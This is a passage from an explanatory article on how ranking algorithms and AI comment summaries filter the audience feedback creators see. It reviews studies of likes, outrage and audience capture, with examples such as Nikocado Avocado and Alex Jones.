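# How audience feedback selected by algorithms changes what creators say and believe

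## How does an algorithm come between creators and their audience?

Platforms such as YouTube, TikTok and X carry far more posts than any user could look at, so each runs a ranking system, which is software that selects and orders the posts each user sees. A creator is anyone who posts for an audience, from an ordinary user to a politician or a full-time professional. Creators see some of the results of their posts, such as views, likes, shares, comments, new followers and sometimes income. This feedback is most of what they learn about their audience.

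Performers and newspaper columnists have always tailored their work to their audiences. But a columnist's readers choose the newspaper themselves, and a comedian can see who is in the room. On a ranked feed, software picks the audience separately for each post, and the creator hears only from the people it picked. Those people may differ considerably from the public, and even from the creator's own followers. If their reactions change what creators say or believe, the software's choice of audience can affect both.

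### The loop, step by step

Ines, an invented creator, makes short videos about food and thinks heavily processed food is a moderate health risk. One week she posts a calm video about reading labels and another, made in a worse mood, that calls a popular breakfast cereal poison.

The ranking system picks the users who see the cereal video, and some of them react. The platform decides how to present those reactions to Ines. She looks at them and makes her next video a little differently, and the loop starts again. Software can alter the feedback when it chooses who sees the video, when it chooses which reactions Ines sees, and when it summarises those reactions for her.

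X gives the most detailed public description of how a large platform makes the choice of viewers. In the May 2026 version of its published code, X describes a feed called For You that gathers posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from strangers that a retrieval model has found. A neural network based on Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, then estimates how likely this particular user is to react to each post in various ways. The post's score is a weighted mix of those estimates. In simplified form:

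score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

The feed is therefore based on predicted reactions. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) notes that these predictions have replaced features that engineers used to write by hand. Under such a system, the cereal video goes mainly to people who the model predicts will react to it, many of whom will have reacted to something similar before.

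It is hard for outsiders to work out how strongly this tilts an audience. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that For You is the default feed, yet the January 2026 release seems to have left out the weights (the w's above) and the data used to train the model. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at that institute, argues that a model trained on likes, replies and reposts will favour angry and insulting posts because they draw quick reactions, even if nobody writes a rule to favour them. This is an expert's reading of the design, and he had no measurements of the feed to support it.

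Even with the full scoring formula, creators could not work out how many people would see a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* examined the formula that the company, then still called Twitter, released in 2023. Paying subscribers' scores were multiplied by two to four, but their gain in reach could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet. This is because a higher score puts a post in front of more users, and their reactions feed back into the ranking. Only the company could know the actual gain, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

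A platform also has its own reason to distribute reach unevenly, which is to get creators to produce more. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a theory paper, models creators who value attention and money and dislike effort. In the model, the platform can change its recommendations from what it would otherwise show in order to give some creators extra attention as a reward for producing more. It may well keep doing this even when it can also pay cash, and under mild conditions it pays cash only to the most able creators. The model doesn't establish whether real platforms behave this way, but it shows how a platform could use reach to reward creators as well as to deliver their work to an audience.

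The ranking system's choice of viewers affects which comments a creator gets. As a made-up example, suppose one person in ten shares the alarm in Ines's cereal video, and 5% of alarmed viewers comment, against 1% of everyone else. If a random 10,000 people see the video, about 50 leave alarmed comments and 90 leave other kinds. Alarmed comments make up 36% of the total, though only 10% of viewers are alarmed, because alarmed viewers comment more often. If the ranking system instead finds 10,000 viewers of whom 60% are alarmed, the counts become 300 and 40, and the alarmed share rises to 88%. Ines would be badly wrong to read these comments as the opinion of the public, even though every one of them is genuine.

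### What the creator gets to see

Ines will read only the comments near the top of the 340, glance at the view count and perhaps open a chart. The platform chose the order of the comments and what the chart shows. If it had chosen differently, she would learn something different from the same reactions.

Some writers turn off their audience metrics to avoid being influenced by them. Thingelstad (2022), in *on audience capture*, describes receiving a report on which links in his weekly newsletter readers had clicked most. He felt certain that knowing this would influence what he wrote about, and saw no way to prove that it hadn't, so he turned off that report and another one. No ranking system decided what his subscribers saw, so his worry was only about seeing the numbers. His decision doesn't prove that the reports would have changed his writing, and he never found out whether they would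 have.

Summaries are the newest of the three places, and here the software puts its own words between the audience and the creator. At its Made On YouTube event, YouTube (2025) announced Ask Studio, a chat tool that answers creators' questions about their channels, and suggested that they ask it what "my community is saying" about their editing style. According to YouTube's help pages, the tool runs on large language models and is open to most adult creators worldwide. It summarises comments, proposes video ideas, titles and thumbnails, and gives feedback on drafts before anyone else has seen them. A YouTube guide includes a sample prompt that asks for three ideas for the next video based on the comments under the last one. With that prompt, the tool handles nearly every step between the audience's reaction and the next post, so Ines need not read any comments herself. Social Media Today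 describes a related test in YouTube Studio, the site's dashboard for creators, in which software sorts comments into topics.

Creators have good reasons to want help understanding their audience. *Proxona* (2024) began with a study of 13 creators, who struggled to tell from likes and comments why viewers stayed or left, and who were often unsure how to adapt. It then introduced a system that turns audience data into personas, simulated viewers a creator can chat with while planning a video. In a user study, the personas helped creators make decisions with an audience in mind, and creators felt as if they were collaborating with that audience. A persona can be a better guide than a count of likes, but its opinion is a model's guess at what a viewer would say, which the creator can't easily check.

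A summary can mislead even if it is true. "Viewers are worried about additives" would be a fair summary of the 340 comments under the cereal video, but it leaves out the 40 that expressed no worry and how the ranking system selected the audience.

### Saying it, believing it, and thinking others believe it

Suppose Ines calls a dozen more products poison over the next few months. Her expression, which is whatever a creator says in public, sincerely or not, has changed, but her private belief, which is what she actually thinks is true, may be the same as before. If her sister asks over dinner whether the cereal is dangerous, Ines may say that it's mostly sugar.

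Ines also has second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe. She may have concluded from her comments that most of the country is frightened of breakfast cereal. That would be a mistake about the public, and she could make it without changing her own view of cereal. But her own view may soon change too, because people often treat the opinions of others as evidence. If thousands of strangers agree that cereal is poison, including some who claim to be nurses, Ines may start to wonder whether she was too relaxed about it.

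The distinction between what creators say and what they believe matters because researchers can observe expression much more easily than belief. Posts are public, dated and available by the million. To learn what a creator privately thinks, researchers have to ask in a setting where the answer has no consequences for the creator, and even then a creator with a brand to protect has reasons not to be fully candid.

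### Three explanations for drift

Suppose a researcher collects food videos over two years and finds that their tone becomes steadily more alarmed, matching what gets the most views. This could have happened in at least three ways.

Ines and others like her may be engaging in strategic adaptation, which means saying what gets rewarded without having to change their minds. This need not be cynical, since a creator can decide that a sensible message needs a frightening title to be heard. If this explanation is right, what creators say publicly should revert soon after the rewards change, and their private answers should stay the same throughout.

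Or creators may have come to believe what they say, which is internalisation. In that case their private answers change too, and their alarm should continue for at least a while after the reward stops. Ines would keep warning her sister about cereal after she stopped getting views.

The remaining possibility is selection, in which creators who suit the audience keep posting and the rest quit. Imagine a hundred new food channels, each rated from 0 to 10 for how alarming its videos are. Half rate 3 and half rate 7, for an average of 5, and none of them ever changes. After two years, 10 of the mild channels and 40 of the alarming ones are still posting, so the average is now 6.2. A chart of the videos would show a drift toward alarm, but only because more of the mild channels quit. To detect this, a researcher has to follow everyone who started, including those who gave up.

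Low earnings suggest that many creators do give up. *Monetizing digital content with network effects* (2024) reports that some top creators made more than $30 million in 2023, and cites an estimate from The Economist that over 99% of creators earn less than the minimum wage. With so many creators close to quitting, a modest difference in how well a channel suits its audience could plausibly determine who is still posting a year later.

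All three can happen together. Ines might exaggerate to get views and gradually come to believe what she says, while her calmer rivals quit making content.

### "Audience capture" and the case of Nikocado Avocado

Audience capture is the popular name for a creator's gradual shift toward what the audience rewards. Bari Weiss brought the phrase to a wide readership in the New York Times in May 2018, crediting it to Eric Weinstein, a mathematician and investor. Weiss was writing about the "intellectual dark web", a loose group of commentators who made their living from their own podcasts and channels. In a passage reproduced in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Intellectual Dark Web* (2018), she observes that stories about left-wing outrage did well with the group's fans, and that its members might find it hard to resist supplying more of them. She thought this probably helped explain why some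 of them talked constantly about the left and much less about threats from the right. Her complaint was mainly about which stories people tell and which they leave out, and it did not depend on anyone having changed their mind.

The blogger Gurwinder Bhogal made a much stronger claim in *The Perils of Audience Capture* in June 2022. He describes audience capture as the "gradual and unwitting replacement of a person's identity" with one made for the audience. He grants that creators make business decisions about what to post, but says something deeper also happens. His mechanism comes from the sociologist Charles Cooley, to whom he credits the line "I am who I think you think I am." On this account, people form their characters by imagining how others see them, so creators who imagine strangers cheering their most outlandish moments will become more outlandish. In the terms above, a second-order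 belief drives the change, which ends in internalisation.

Bhogal's main example is Nicholas Perry, an American YouTuber who performs as Nikocado Avocado. Perry started out playing the violin and promoting veganism, and attracted little attention. He then gave up veganism and began making mukbang videos, in which the host eats large meals while talking to the camera. Viewers dared him to eat more, he obliged, and he eventually filmed himself eating entire fast-food menus. By 2022 he had over six million subscribers across six channels and had gained a great deal of weight. Bhogal concluded that Perry's persona had taken him over and that he seemed unable to escape it.

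Perry had already offered a different account. In a 2021 interview with MEL Magazine, he called his on-screen life "completely scripted", including the public fights with his husband, and said he had taken "the path of a trainwreck" because he knew it sold. By this account, he was adapting strategically. The reporter was not convinced and wondered whether Perry could still tell the act from the truth. Hours after the call, Perry posted a video in which he sobbed about a breakup.

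In September 2024, Perry revealed that he had lost 250 pounds. He had spent two years losing the weight while uploading videos recorded beforehand. According to the Daily Dot, he had released a video as recently as that May announcing that he was giving up on weight loss. He declared himself "two steps ahead of everyone". For those two years, at least, Perry was clearly different from the character he played, which counts against the claim that the character had replaced him. But it doesn't settle whether that was true in 2018 or 2021. He could have been captured by his audience for years and then escaped. He also had good reason to say that he had planned everything, since the reveal drew 26 million views in two days.

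It is also unclear which audience captured Perry. He told MEL that his first mukbangs were a "middle finger" to the vegans who made up most of his viewers, so he was defying his existing audience when he made the decisive change. The vegans' angry reactions spread the videos and brought in a new audience, which is the one Bhogal describes.

All three explanations fit the public record. Perry would have uploaded much the same videos whether he was playing a glutton for money or becoming one. His own testimony can't settle the question, because mystery about who he really is forms part of what he sells. The example is also subject to selection, since people tried all sorts of things on YouTube in 2016, and those whose experiments failed, or who felt pressure from their audience and stopped, did not end up in essays about audience capture. There is also no one with the same temperament but different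 viewers to compare him with.

Bhogal's political examples have the same problem. He describes Maajid Nawaz, a former radio host, turning toward conspiracy theories as he gained a new and generous following. Bhogal says the need to satisfy these followers seems to have driven Nawaz on "consciously or unconsciously", a phrase that covers both strategic adaptation and internalisation. Bhogal says he avoided the worst of this himself by cultivating open-minded followers, so that any influence they had would make him more like the person he wanted to be. If he is right, whoever controls a ranking system could choose a creator's audience instead, and influence the creator toward becoming a different person from the one they wanted to be.

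## Do people post more of what gets approved?

A single career like Perry's can't show how feedback affects people in general. Ordinary users are easier to study because there are millions of them, most have no income or brand to protect, and an experimenter can give some of them extra approval at random and compare them with the rest. Some, but not all, of these experiments show that approval gets people to post a little more often. The evidence on what they post is more mixed, and none of the studies below measured a change of opinion.

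### How often people post

Reward learning means learning from the results of one's own actions. A rat that sometimes gets food when it presses a lever learns to expect a certain amount. It then presses more when it gets more than it expected, and less when it gets less. Psychologists call the gap between the expected and the actual reward a prediction error. The rat doesn't need to understand why the lever works, and a person might likewise post more after a popular photo without deciding to.

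Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, applied this theory to the question of when people post, with likes in place of food. Posting again at once takes effort. But waiting has a cost too, because the user goes without the likes that the next post would have brought, and this cost is higher for someone whose posts usually do well. A simple version of the trade-off looks like this:

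cost of waiting a time τ = C/τ + R × τ

The ideal gap between posts is τ = √(C/R), where C is the effort of posting and R is the average rate at which likes come in. If Ines's likes start coming in four times as fast, her ideal gap halves. The researchers' model adds learning, since the user doesn't know R. She estimates it from the likes on each post and adjusts her timing whenever a post gets more or fewer likes than she expected.

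The researchers fitted the learning model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half were Instagram users, and the rest belonged to forums on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, where few people have a commercial reason to post. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. Instagram users waited about 18% (roughly eight hours) less before posting again when their estimated rate of likes was high than when it was low. On the three forums, the wait was 8%, 16% and 18% shorter.

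The researchers then ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes on a mock social network for 25 minutes. The likes seemed to come from other participants, but software drew them at random, giving each post 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People took 10.9% longer between posts when they got fewer likes. Meme quality can't explain this difference because it didn't affect the number of likes. But the researchers again measured the time between posts, so the experiment doesn't show whether likes changed what people chose to post.

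Teenagers may respond to likes slightly more strongly than adults. Da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, fitted the same kind of model to data from 16,613 Instagram users. They compared learning rates, which measure how much an unexpected number of likes changes when a person posts. The average rate was 44% higher among 13- to 19-year-olds than among people in their thirties, but individuals varied so much that the standardised difference was only 0.08. If learning rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen teenager would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult only about 52% of the time.

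In an experiment with 194 people, the same researchers gave participants plenty of likes and then far fewer. The drop hurt the adolescents' mood about twice as much as the adults', but its effect on posting did not differ between the two groups. Feedback can evidently affect one group's mood more than another's without affecting its posting more.

Outside experiments, it's hard to tell what likes cause. Someone on holiday takes better pictures than usual and posts more of them, so likes and posting rise together even if neither affects the other. Lindström and colleagues adjusted for the day of the week and for how many posts the user had already made, but not for holidays. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026) point out in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* that being active and skilled gets users more reactions, and that a big news event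 can raise both posting and reactions.

Srinivasan (2023) used nearly every Reddit post from 2005 to 2022, more than two billion of them, to study what users do after they "go viral", which he defined as having a post reach the top fifth for attention. Over the next month, those users posted 183% more per day than users whose posts did not go viral. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between users, but it can't fully rule out that a burst of enthusiasm led some users both to write a popular post and to keep posting.

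Twitter ran an experiment that avoids this problem. In September 2021, the company randomly chose a third of 4.9 million users and, for about two weeks, multiplied the ranking scores of all their tweets by 16, so more people saw them. The users weren't told, and every reaction they received was genuine. Mummalaneni and colleagues report that boosted users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies during the experiment, against 269 for the others. Over the following two weeks, the boosted users wrote 1.7% more tweets and spent 1% more time on the site.

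The 1.7% effect can't be compared directly with the 183% figure because they measure different things. Most of the extra reactions went to accounts that were already popular, so the boost barely reached the typical user, and the median number of reactions was 8 in both groups. It is also unclear how much each reaction mattered. A simple estimate is 1.5 extra tweets per thousand extra reactions, while a model that lets the response differ between users gives an average of 42. The simple estimate probably gives too much weight to popular accounts, whose owners may care little about another thousand reactions.

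The flexible model also suggests that a few people respond far more than others. Each extra reaction led the most responsive 1% of users to spend over two more minutes on Twitter, compared with about seven seconds for everyone else. The most responsive users tended to have older accounts and more followers, but used the site less regularly. A platform that wanted more activity could therefore identify such users and encourage them. However, boosted users may also have gained followers, and Mummalaneni and colleagues could not completely rule out that this contributed to the effect.

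Earlier experiments on approval gave mixed results. According to a review by Mummalaneni and colleagues, two experiments that directly changed the feedback contributors got found no significant effect on their activity, but both were fairly small. A third, which encouraged people's peers to give more feedback, found a positive effect. The marketing researchers Toubia and Stephen added fake followers to randomly chosen Twitter accounts. They concluded that people tweet partly because they enjoy it, but more because of how it makes them look to others.

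Asking people to post also increases how much they post. In *The Impact of Social Nudges on User-Generated Content for Social Network Platforms*, Zeng et al. studied almost a million creators on a video platform, some of whom could receive messages from other users encouraging them to upload. Those creators uploaded about 12% more videos in the 24 hours after the first message. The messages were requests rather than approval of particular videos, so creators couldn't learn from them which videos to make.

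### What people post about

Approval can explain why Ines keeps returning to cereal only if approval of one post makes the next one more like it. It would not be enough for approval to make people post more.

In *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, Burtch, He and colleagues (2022) anonymously gave Reddit Gold, a paid award that any user could buy for another, to posts by 905 randomly chosen Reddit users over two months. The recipients then wrote longer posts and posted more often, and their new posts were more similar to the awarded ones than they would have been without the award. An earlier version of the paper, *Peer Recognition Increases Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* (2019), reports this increase in similarity on three different measures of text similarity.

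The effects were strongest among newcomers, who may know least about what a community likes. Burtch and colleagues consider the overall result good for Reddit, because newcomers' posts are more original to begin with and the awards led them to write more. But after a single award from a stranger, an individual newcomer's later posts covered a narrower range. The measures compare texts, so they can detect a shift in topic or style, but they are poor at detecting a change of stance, because a post attacking a sugar tax and a post defending it use many of the same words.

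Recognition can also push people away from what they did before. On a social network for digital art, Huang and Narayanan (2020), in *Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing*, ran an experiment that gave some users' work extra attention and recognition, and those users then produced more. Huang, Kaul and Narayanan, in *Novelty in Content Creation*, used image recognition software to compare the pictures. Creators who had received recognition made work that was less like both the recognised piece and their earlier work. Perhaps an artist takes recognition as permission to experiment, while a newcomer to Reddit takes an award as a hint about what the forum wants. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

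The most recent Reddit experiment found almost no effect. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) studied 2,442 posts and comments between April 2025 and January 2026. Most received an award worth a dollar from an account that looked like either a person or a bot. The accompanying message either praised the writer's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the writer had won a lottery. A control group got nothing.

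This design could have shown people doing more of the specific thing they were praised for, but it did not. In the 12 hours after an award, people praised for their logic did not write more analytically, and people praised for their integrity did not use more moral language. No award made people post more than the control group. Lottery awards from bots seemed to make recipients post less and in a less positive tone.

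The evidence that the lottery did harm is weak, because Oda and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for the number of them. The null results on language are also weak evidence, because only 545 people, or about 60 in each group, wrote enough before and after the award to be analysed. Many recipients did notice the awards, though, and some replied to say thank you, mostly to accounts that looked human. Among those who replied to a human-looking account, praise for moral integrity was associated with more posting. But people who thank a stranger may be more active anyway, so comparing them with the whole control group is not a fair test.

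Several differences could explain why awards worked in the earlier experiment but not in this one. Burtch and colleagues compared one award with no award in a much larger sample, while Oda and colleagues split theirs into nine groups. The earlier awards were also anonymous. Between the two experiments, Reddit replaced its award system with a more commercial one, which may have made awards less meaningful. Users may also have become more suspicious of praise from strangers now that so many accounts are automated. If so, approval from people a user recognises could still have the old effect, but the experiment can't show whether this is true.

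### How angry people sound

The evidence that people learn from likes is strongest for tone. The emotion researchers have studied most closely is moral outrage, which is anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, together with a wish to blame or punish someone for it.

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about the Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the others about a passenger dragged off a United Airlines plane. The researchers trained software that recognised outrage with about 75% accuracy, then tested whether people expressed more outrage the day after their outraged tweets did well.

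If someone's outraged tweets got twice as much feedback as usual, the model predicted only 2–3% more outrage the next day. The analysis adjusted for how much the person tweeted, how many followers they had, how outraged they had been over the past week and how much feedback their other tweets got. Recent feedback had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. The same analysis of negative tweets in general found a smaller effect in the Kavanaugh group and none in the airline group.

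These are still observational results, and people can learn to express outrage without being rewarded for it. If everyone in Ines's new online group rants about food companies, she may start ranting before she has received a single like. Brady and colleagues saw signs of this on Twitter, where users surrounded by people with more extreme politics expressed more outrage than their own politics would suggest and were less affected by likes. But outraged people may also seek out others with extreme politics, which would produce the same pattern.

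The researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each on a mock version of Twitter to distinguish between learning from rewards and copying the group. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their "new network". Three quarters of these tweets expressed outrage in one condition, and none did in the other. Participants then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral tweet on the same topic, and saw how many likes each chosen tweet received. They made the first choice before any feedback, so it could only reflect what they had seen others do. Changes over the later choices showed what they learned from likes.

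Both the tweets participants saw from their network and the likes they received affected what they chose to post. In the first experiment, participants who had seen outraged tweets chose the outraged tweet first, by odds of about five to one. Those who had seen neutral tweets tended to start with the neutral one. Outraged tweets then earned more likes in both conditions, and both groups increasingly chose them. The change was larger in the neutral group, whose members had to learn from the likes that their network rewarded outrage.

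In the second experiment, tweets earned more likes when their tone matched the network's. Participants in a neutral network learned to choose neutral tweets at least as readily as those in an outraged network learned to choose outrage. People moved toward whatever earned likes rather than simply being drawn to outrage, so a system that rewarded calm could make them sound calmer.

Participants in these experiments could change their tone but had little chance to change their political position, because all of them were liberals and the tweets took a left-leaning view. A participant might end up attacking Donald Trump more furiously, for example, but did not have the option of defending him.

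Brady and colleagues argue that platforms can influence users' moral behaviour, even if nobody intends this, because ranking affects how many likes a post gets. This inference is reasonable, but each experiment tested only part of it. Twitter changed the ranking and counted how many tweets people wrote, but didn't analyse their tone. Brady and colleagues recorded tone, but they assigned the likes themselves, without a ranking system. An experiment could test the whole inference by boosting only a person's outraged tweets, or only their calm ones, and then tracking the tone of their later tweets.

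### What people share, and whether they believe it

A reward can also affect whether people are willing to spread false information. Alizadeh, Hoes and Gilardi (2023), in *Tokenization of social media engagements*, showed 1,501 Americans 15 headlines about COVID-19. Five were false, five were true and neutral, and five were true but strongly partisan. Some participants first read about a world in which platforms turn likes, comments and shares into reputation points, a digital asset with some value. All participants then said which headlines they would consider sharing.

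The prospect of earning points raised participants' willingness to share false headlines by about nine percentage points. When participants read that they could also lose points for posting misinformation or hate speech, the increase was about four percentage points, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded people who had failed a comprehension check about the scenario. Whether the rules for earning points were clear or vague made no difference.

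However, the points mainly made people more willing to share news of any kind, not false news in particular. Averaged over all versions of the scheme, willingness to share rose by 6 percentage points for false headlines, 14 for partisan ones and 16 for neutral ones. The scheme was also hypothetical, so participants said what they would do for points but had no chance to learn from receiving them.

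Alizadeh and colleagues did not ask participants whether they thought the headlines were true. Some may have known a headline was false and shared it because they expected it to earn points. Others may have already believed it but shared it only because of the points. Still others may have found a headline more credible once they could gain from sharing it. All three would produce the same increase in sharing, but only the last involves a change of belief.

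The outrage experiments leave the same question open. Brady and colleagues stress that they measured expressed outrage, not the emotion, and suggest that social media may separate the two. If people post more outrage than they feel, readers may conclude that others are angrier than they are. Likes would then distort second-order beliefs even if the people posting the outrage were calm. The experiments were not suited to testing whether participants felt the outrage they expressed. The researchers told participants to collect as many likes as they could and offered a possible bonus for doing so, which gave even those who found the outraged tweets ridiculous a good reason to choose them.

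Butler, Lamont and colleagues (2023) warn in *The (Mis)Information Game* that cash prizes for likes make it hard to isolate the effect of social approval. They built a free simulator of a social network in which participants can gain or lose followers depending on how they respond to true and false posts. None of the studies described here tested whether participants privately believed a false claim once the rewards for sharing it had stopped. A researcher could test this with such a simulator by rewarding one group with followers for sharing the claim, giving another group no such reward, and afterwards asking both groups in private whether the claim is true.

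## Do professional creators follow their audience or lead it?

Full-time creators have more reason than ordinary users to give people what they want, because their income depends on it. But they also have more influence over what people want, since a host with a million subscribers can get them talking about something new. When a channel and its viewers grow angrier together, either could have led the other, or both could be reacting to the same news. Researchers have mostly observed professionals rather than experimented on them, so it is hard to tell these possibilities apart. The best evidence that feedback changes what public figures post comes from research on members of the US Congress. The evidence from YouTube is weaker, and some of it suggests that creators follow their audience while some suggests that they lead it.

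### Do audiences make YouTubers?

In *The YouTube Apparatus*, the political scientist Munger (2024) argues that demand creates its own supply. YouTube automatically counts every view, like and comment, and he thinks creators who see those counts adapt their videos in response. He concludes that YouTubers are "not 'Creators' but Creations". He also thinks researchers have focused too much on whether YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers and too little on how viewers influence creators.

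He argues, in part, that creators are much more involved with YouTube than viewers are. For most viewers, YouTube is a fraction of everything they watch, read and hear from friends. Creators depend on it, and they mainly consume figures about their own audience there. He therefore expects feedback to change creators more than videos change viewers.

Munger's clearest example is a type of video for very young children, which some channels assemble automatically from stock animations, audio tracks and lists of keywords. He argues that these videos would quickly disappear if toddlers stopped watching. This is a convincing case of demand creating supply, but an unusually easy one, because the people who make the videos aren't expressing opinions. Political commentators usually have opinions before they have an audience, and those opinions could keep them from following demand.

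He collected data on 2,205 political YouTube channels, with 1.4 million videos and 85 billion views over more than fifteen years. He and his collaborators classed each channel as independent or as affiliated with a larger organisation, such as a television station, an advocacy group or a party. About four in five were independent. Affiliated channels often upload clips made for television, and some turn off comments. Independent creators need devoted fans because YouTube's rules can cut off their advertising income and leave them relying on donations, memberships and merchandise. Fans who pay monthly can cancel if they dislike what a creator says.

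Throughout the period, independent channels got more likes per view than affiliated channels with the same politics. They generally got more comments per view too, although affiliated channels on the left and right later narrowed the gap. So independent creators receive more of the kind of feedback that might change them. The comparison doesn't show that this feedback changed them, since a host who never adjusts to the audience might also attract devoted fans.

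Munger set out to describe patterns, and he deliberately avoids estimating how much of what appears on YouTube is due to audiences and how much to creators. His data also can't show an individual creator's politics changing, because he labelled each channel according to its most recent politics and applied that label to all its videos. Dave Rubin, a host who moved from the centre to the right, therefore counts as right-wing from the start.

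Some patterns suggest that creators moved before their audience did. Independent right-wing channels began uploading far more videos in 2016, but their views grew only after a long delay. These creators may have foreseen the demand or helped to create it. The political climate also seems to have affected who joined YouTube. The number of new independent left-wing channels rose most in 2011, the year after Republicans won the midterm elections, and the number of new independent right-wing channels rose most in 2013, after Barack Obama's re-election. The overall mix of political videos can therefore change a great deal just because different people start channels.

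### Which moves first, the videos or the viewers?

One way to investigate this is to check whether changes in what channels upload come before or after changes in what people watch. Chandio and Nithyanand did this in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2025), using data from 1,100 American adults who answered surveys in August 2021 and August 2022 and let a polling company record what they watched on YouTube in between.

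The surveys covered race, abortion, immigration, vaccines and climate change, and each person answered questions on two of these. People rated, for example, whether they would support a group that fought for their beliefs even if it sometimes broke the law or used violence. So "extreme" here means willing to support illegal or violent action, whatever the cause. The researchers classed people as "more extreme" if their largest increase on any issue was well above average, and as stable if it was close to average. After the researchers dropped anyone who had watched fewer than 50 videos, 52 viewers remained in the more extreme group and 286 in the stable group.

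Software then scored each video's title and transcript, mainly by counting words associated with themes such as anger, grievance and power. The videos watched by the more extreme group scored 6.8% higher on anger and 13% higher on grievance. Oddly, this group's exposure to angry language fell during the year its attitudes hardened.

The researchers also identified 34 channels that the more extreme group watched unusually heavily. The language on these channels was 39.8% angrier than on 203 channels that the group watched less than expected. But 70% of the 34 were news channels, including CNN, MSNBC, Fox and The Ben Shapiro Show, compared with 34% of the 203. The 203 also included FailArmy and The Kelly Clarkson Show. News about war and inflation is bound to contain angrier words than a celebrity talk show, so subject matter may explain much of the gap.

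To see which side moved first, Chandio and Nithyanand used Granger tests, which ask whether one series of numbers helps to predict another. Suppose we want to predict how angry the videos that people watch today will be. We can start with how angry their videos were over the past few days, and then add how angry the channels' recent uploads were:

viewing today = a + b × viewing on recent days + c × uploads on recent days

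If including past uploads significantly improves predictions of viewing, uploads are said to "Granger-cause" viewing. Swapping the two series tests whether viewing Granger-causes uploads. The name is misleading because one series can help predict another without causing it, as a falling barometer helps predict a storm.

The researchers ran the tests for six features of language, in both directions and for both groups. They removed from the upload series any video that people in the study had watched, so that no video was in both series. The table gives the F statistic for each test, which is larger when the added series improves the prediction more. An asterisk marks a result that is significant at the 5% level.

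| Feature of language | More extreme: uploads predict viewing | More extreme: viewing predicts uploads | Stable: uploads predict viewing | Stable: viewing predicts uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3.20* | 3.38* | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| Grievance | 1.63 | 2.08 | 1.78 | 1.51 |
| Power | 2.77* | 0.92 | 1.62 | 0.74 |
| Negative tone | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 2.58* |
| In-group words | 1.89 | 1.78 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
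| Out-group words | 3.79* | 1.02 | 0.08 | 3.22* |

In the more extreme group, uploads helped to predict viewing for three features, while viewing helped to predict uploads only for anger. Chandio and Nithyanand conclude that creators mostly lead viewers in this group, but that the two influence each other on anger, as audience capture would suggest. They also suggest that viewers have the stronger influence on anger, but the two values, 3.38 and 3.20, are too close to support that.

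Among stable viewers, by contrast, viewing predicted uploads for two features, but uploads did not predict viewing for any feature. The two groups together produced three significant results in each direction, so the evidence that creators lead comes only from the 52 more extreme viewers.

Even these six results may be partly luck. With 24 tests at the 5% level, we should expect about one false positive. But for each test, the researchers reported the time lag that gave the lowest p-value, which makes false positives more likely. The reported lags range from one to five days. If the researchers tried all five, and the attempts were independent, each test would have a 23% chance of a false positive, and we should expect five or six in total. Attempts at neighbouring lags are not fully independent, so the expected number is somewhere between these two estimates.

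CNN did not change its coverage because of what 52 people watched, so the tests also depend on those people representing a much larger audience. News events could also have affected both series. Angry language rose sharply around the time Russia invaded Ukraine, and if channels covered the invasion at once while some viewers caught up days later, the channels would appear to lead. Chandio and Nithyanand acknowledge that their tests can't establish causes. They also averaged the tone of many channels, so they could not have detected a single host who was following his audience. And angry words in a news report are weak evidence of what the newsreader believes.

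### What happens when a host disappoints the fans?

Comments allow a closer look at how an audience might put pressure on one creator. For years, the American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones told his followers that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School was a hoax. As his legal and financial risks grew, he began to back away from the claim. In a June 2017 interview with Megyn Kelly of NBC, he partly took it back and said he hadn't created the story.

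*Alex, DO NOT BACKPEDAL ON SANDY HOOK!* (Jurg, Tuters and Picone, 2024) analysed 1.8 million comments on Alex Jones's YouTube channel. Commenters who mentioned Jones by name were mostly affectionate, and many sent him blessings or birthday wishes. But the researchers also read 1,423 comments containing the words "Sandy Hook", and many of these were furious. Fans called him a sell-out and a shill. Some complained that they had spent countless hours investigating the shooting, as he had always urged them to, and that he had then abandoned their work. Others claimed, often in antisemitic terms, that he had been part of the conspiracy all along.

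These fans wanted Jones to stay the same. Audience capture usually means a gradual shift, but an audience can also prevent a creator from moderating or admitting a mistake. A chart of that creator's videos would show no drift, even if the audience was the only reason they stayed the same.

In this case, however, the pressure seems to have failed. Jones had already dropped much of his Sandy Hook coverage before the interview, and he still backed away from the claim on television. The angry fans also appear to have been a small minority, since fewer than one in a thousand comments were about Sandy Hook, although Jones or YouTube may have deleted some. Jurg and colleagues did not try to measure whether the comments influenced him, and YouTube removed his channel in August 2018, which left little time to see whether he would give in.

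News organisations may face similar pressure from their readers. In *Audience Capture, Selective Exposure, Affective Assimilation or Ideological Sorting?*, Malkamäki and Gronow (2026) looked for signs of it in Finland, where the main news outlets are not closely tied to political parties. They collected 107,005 Twitter posts from 2015 to 2023 that linked to news articles about climate change, and sorted the 10,646 users who wrote them into three political blocs by whom they retweeted.

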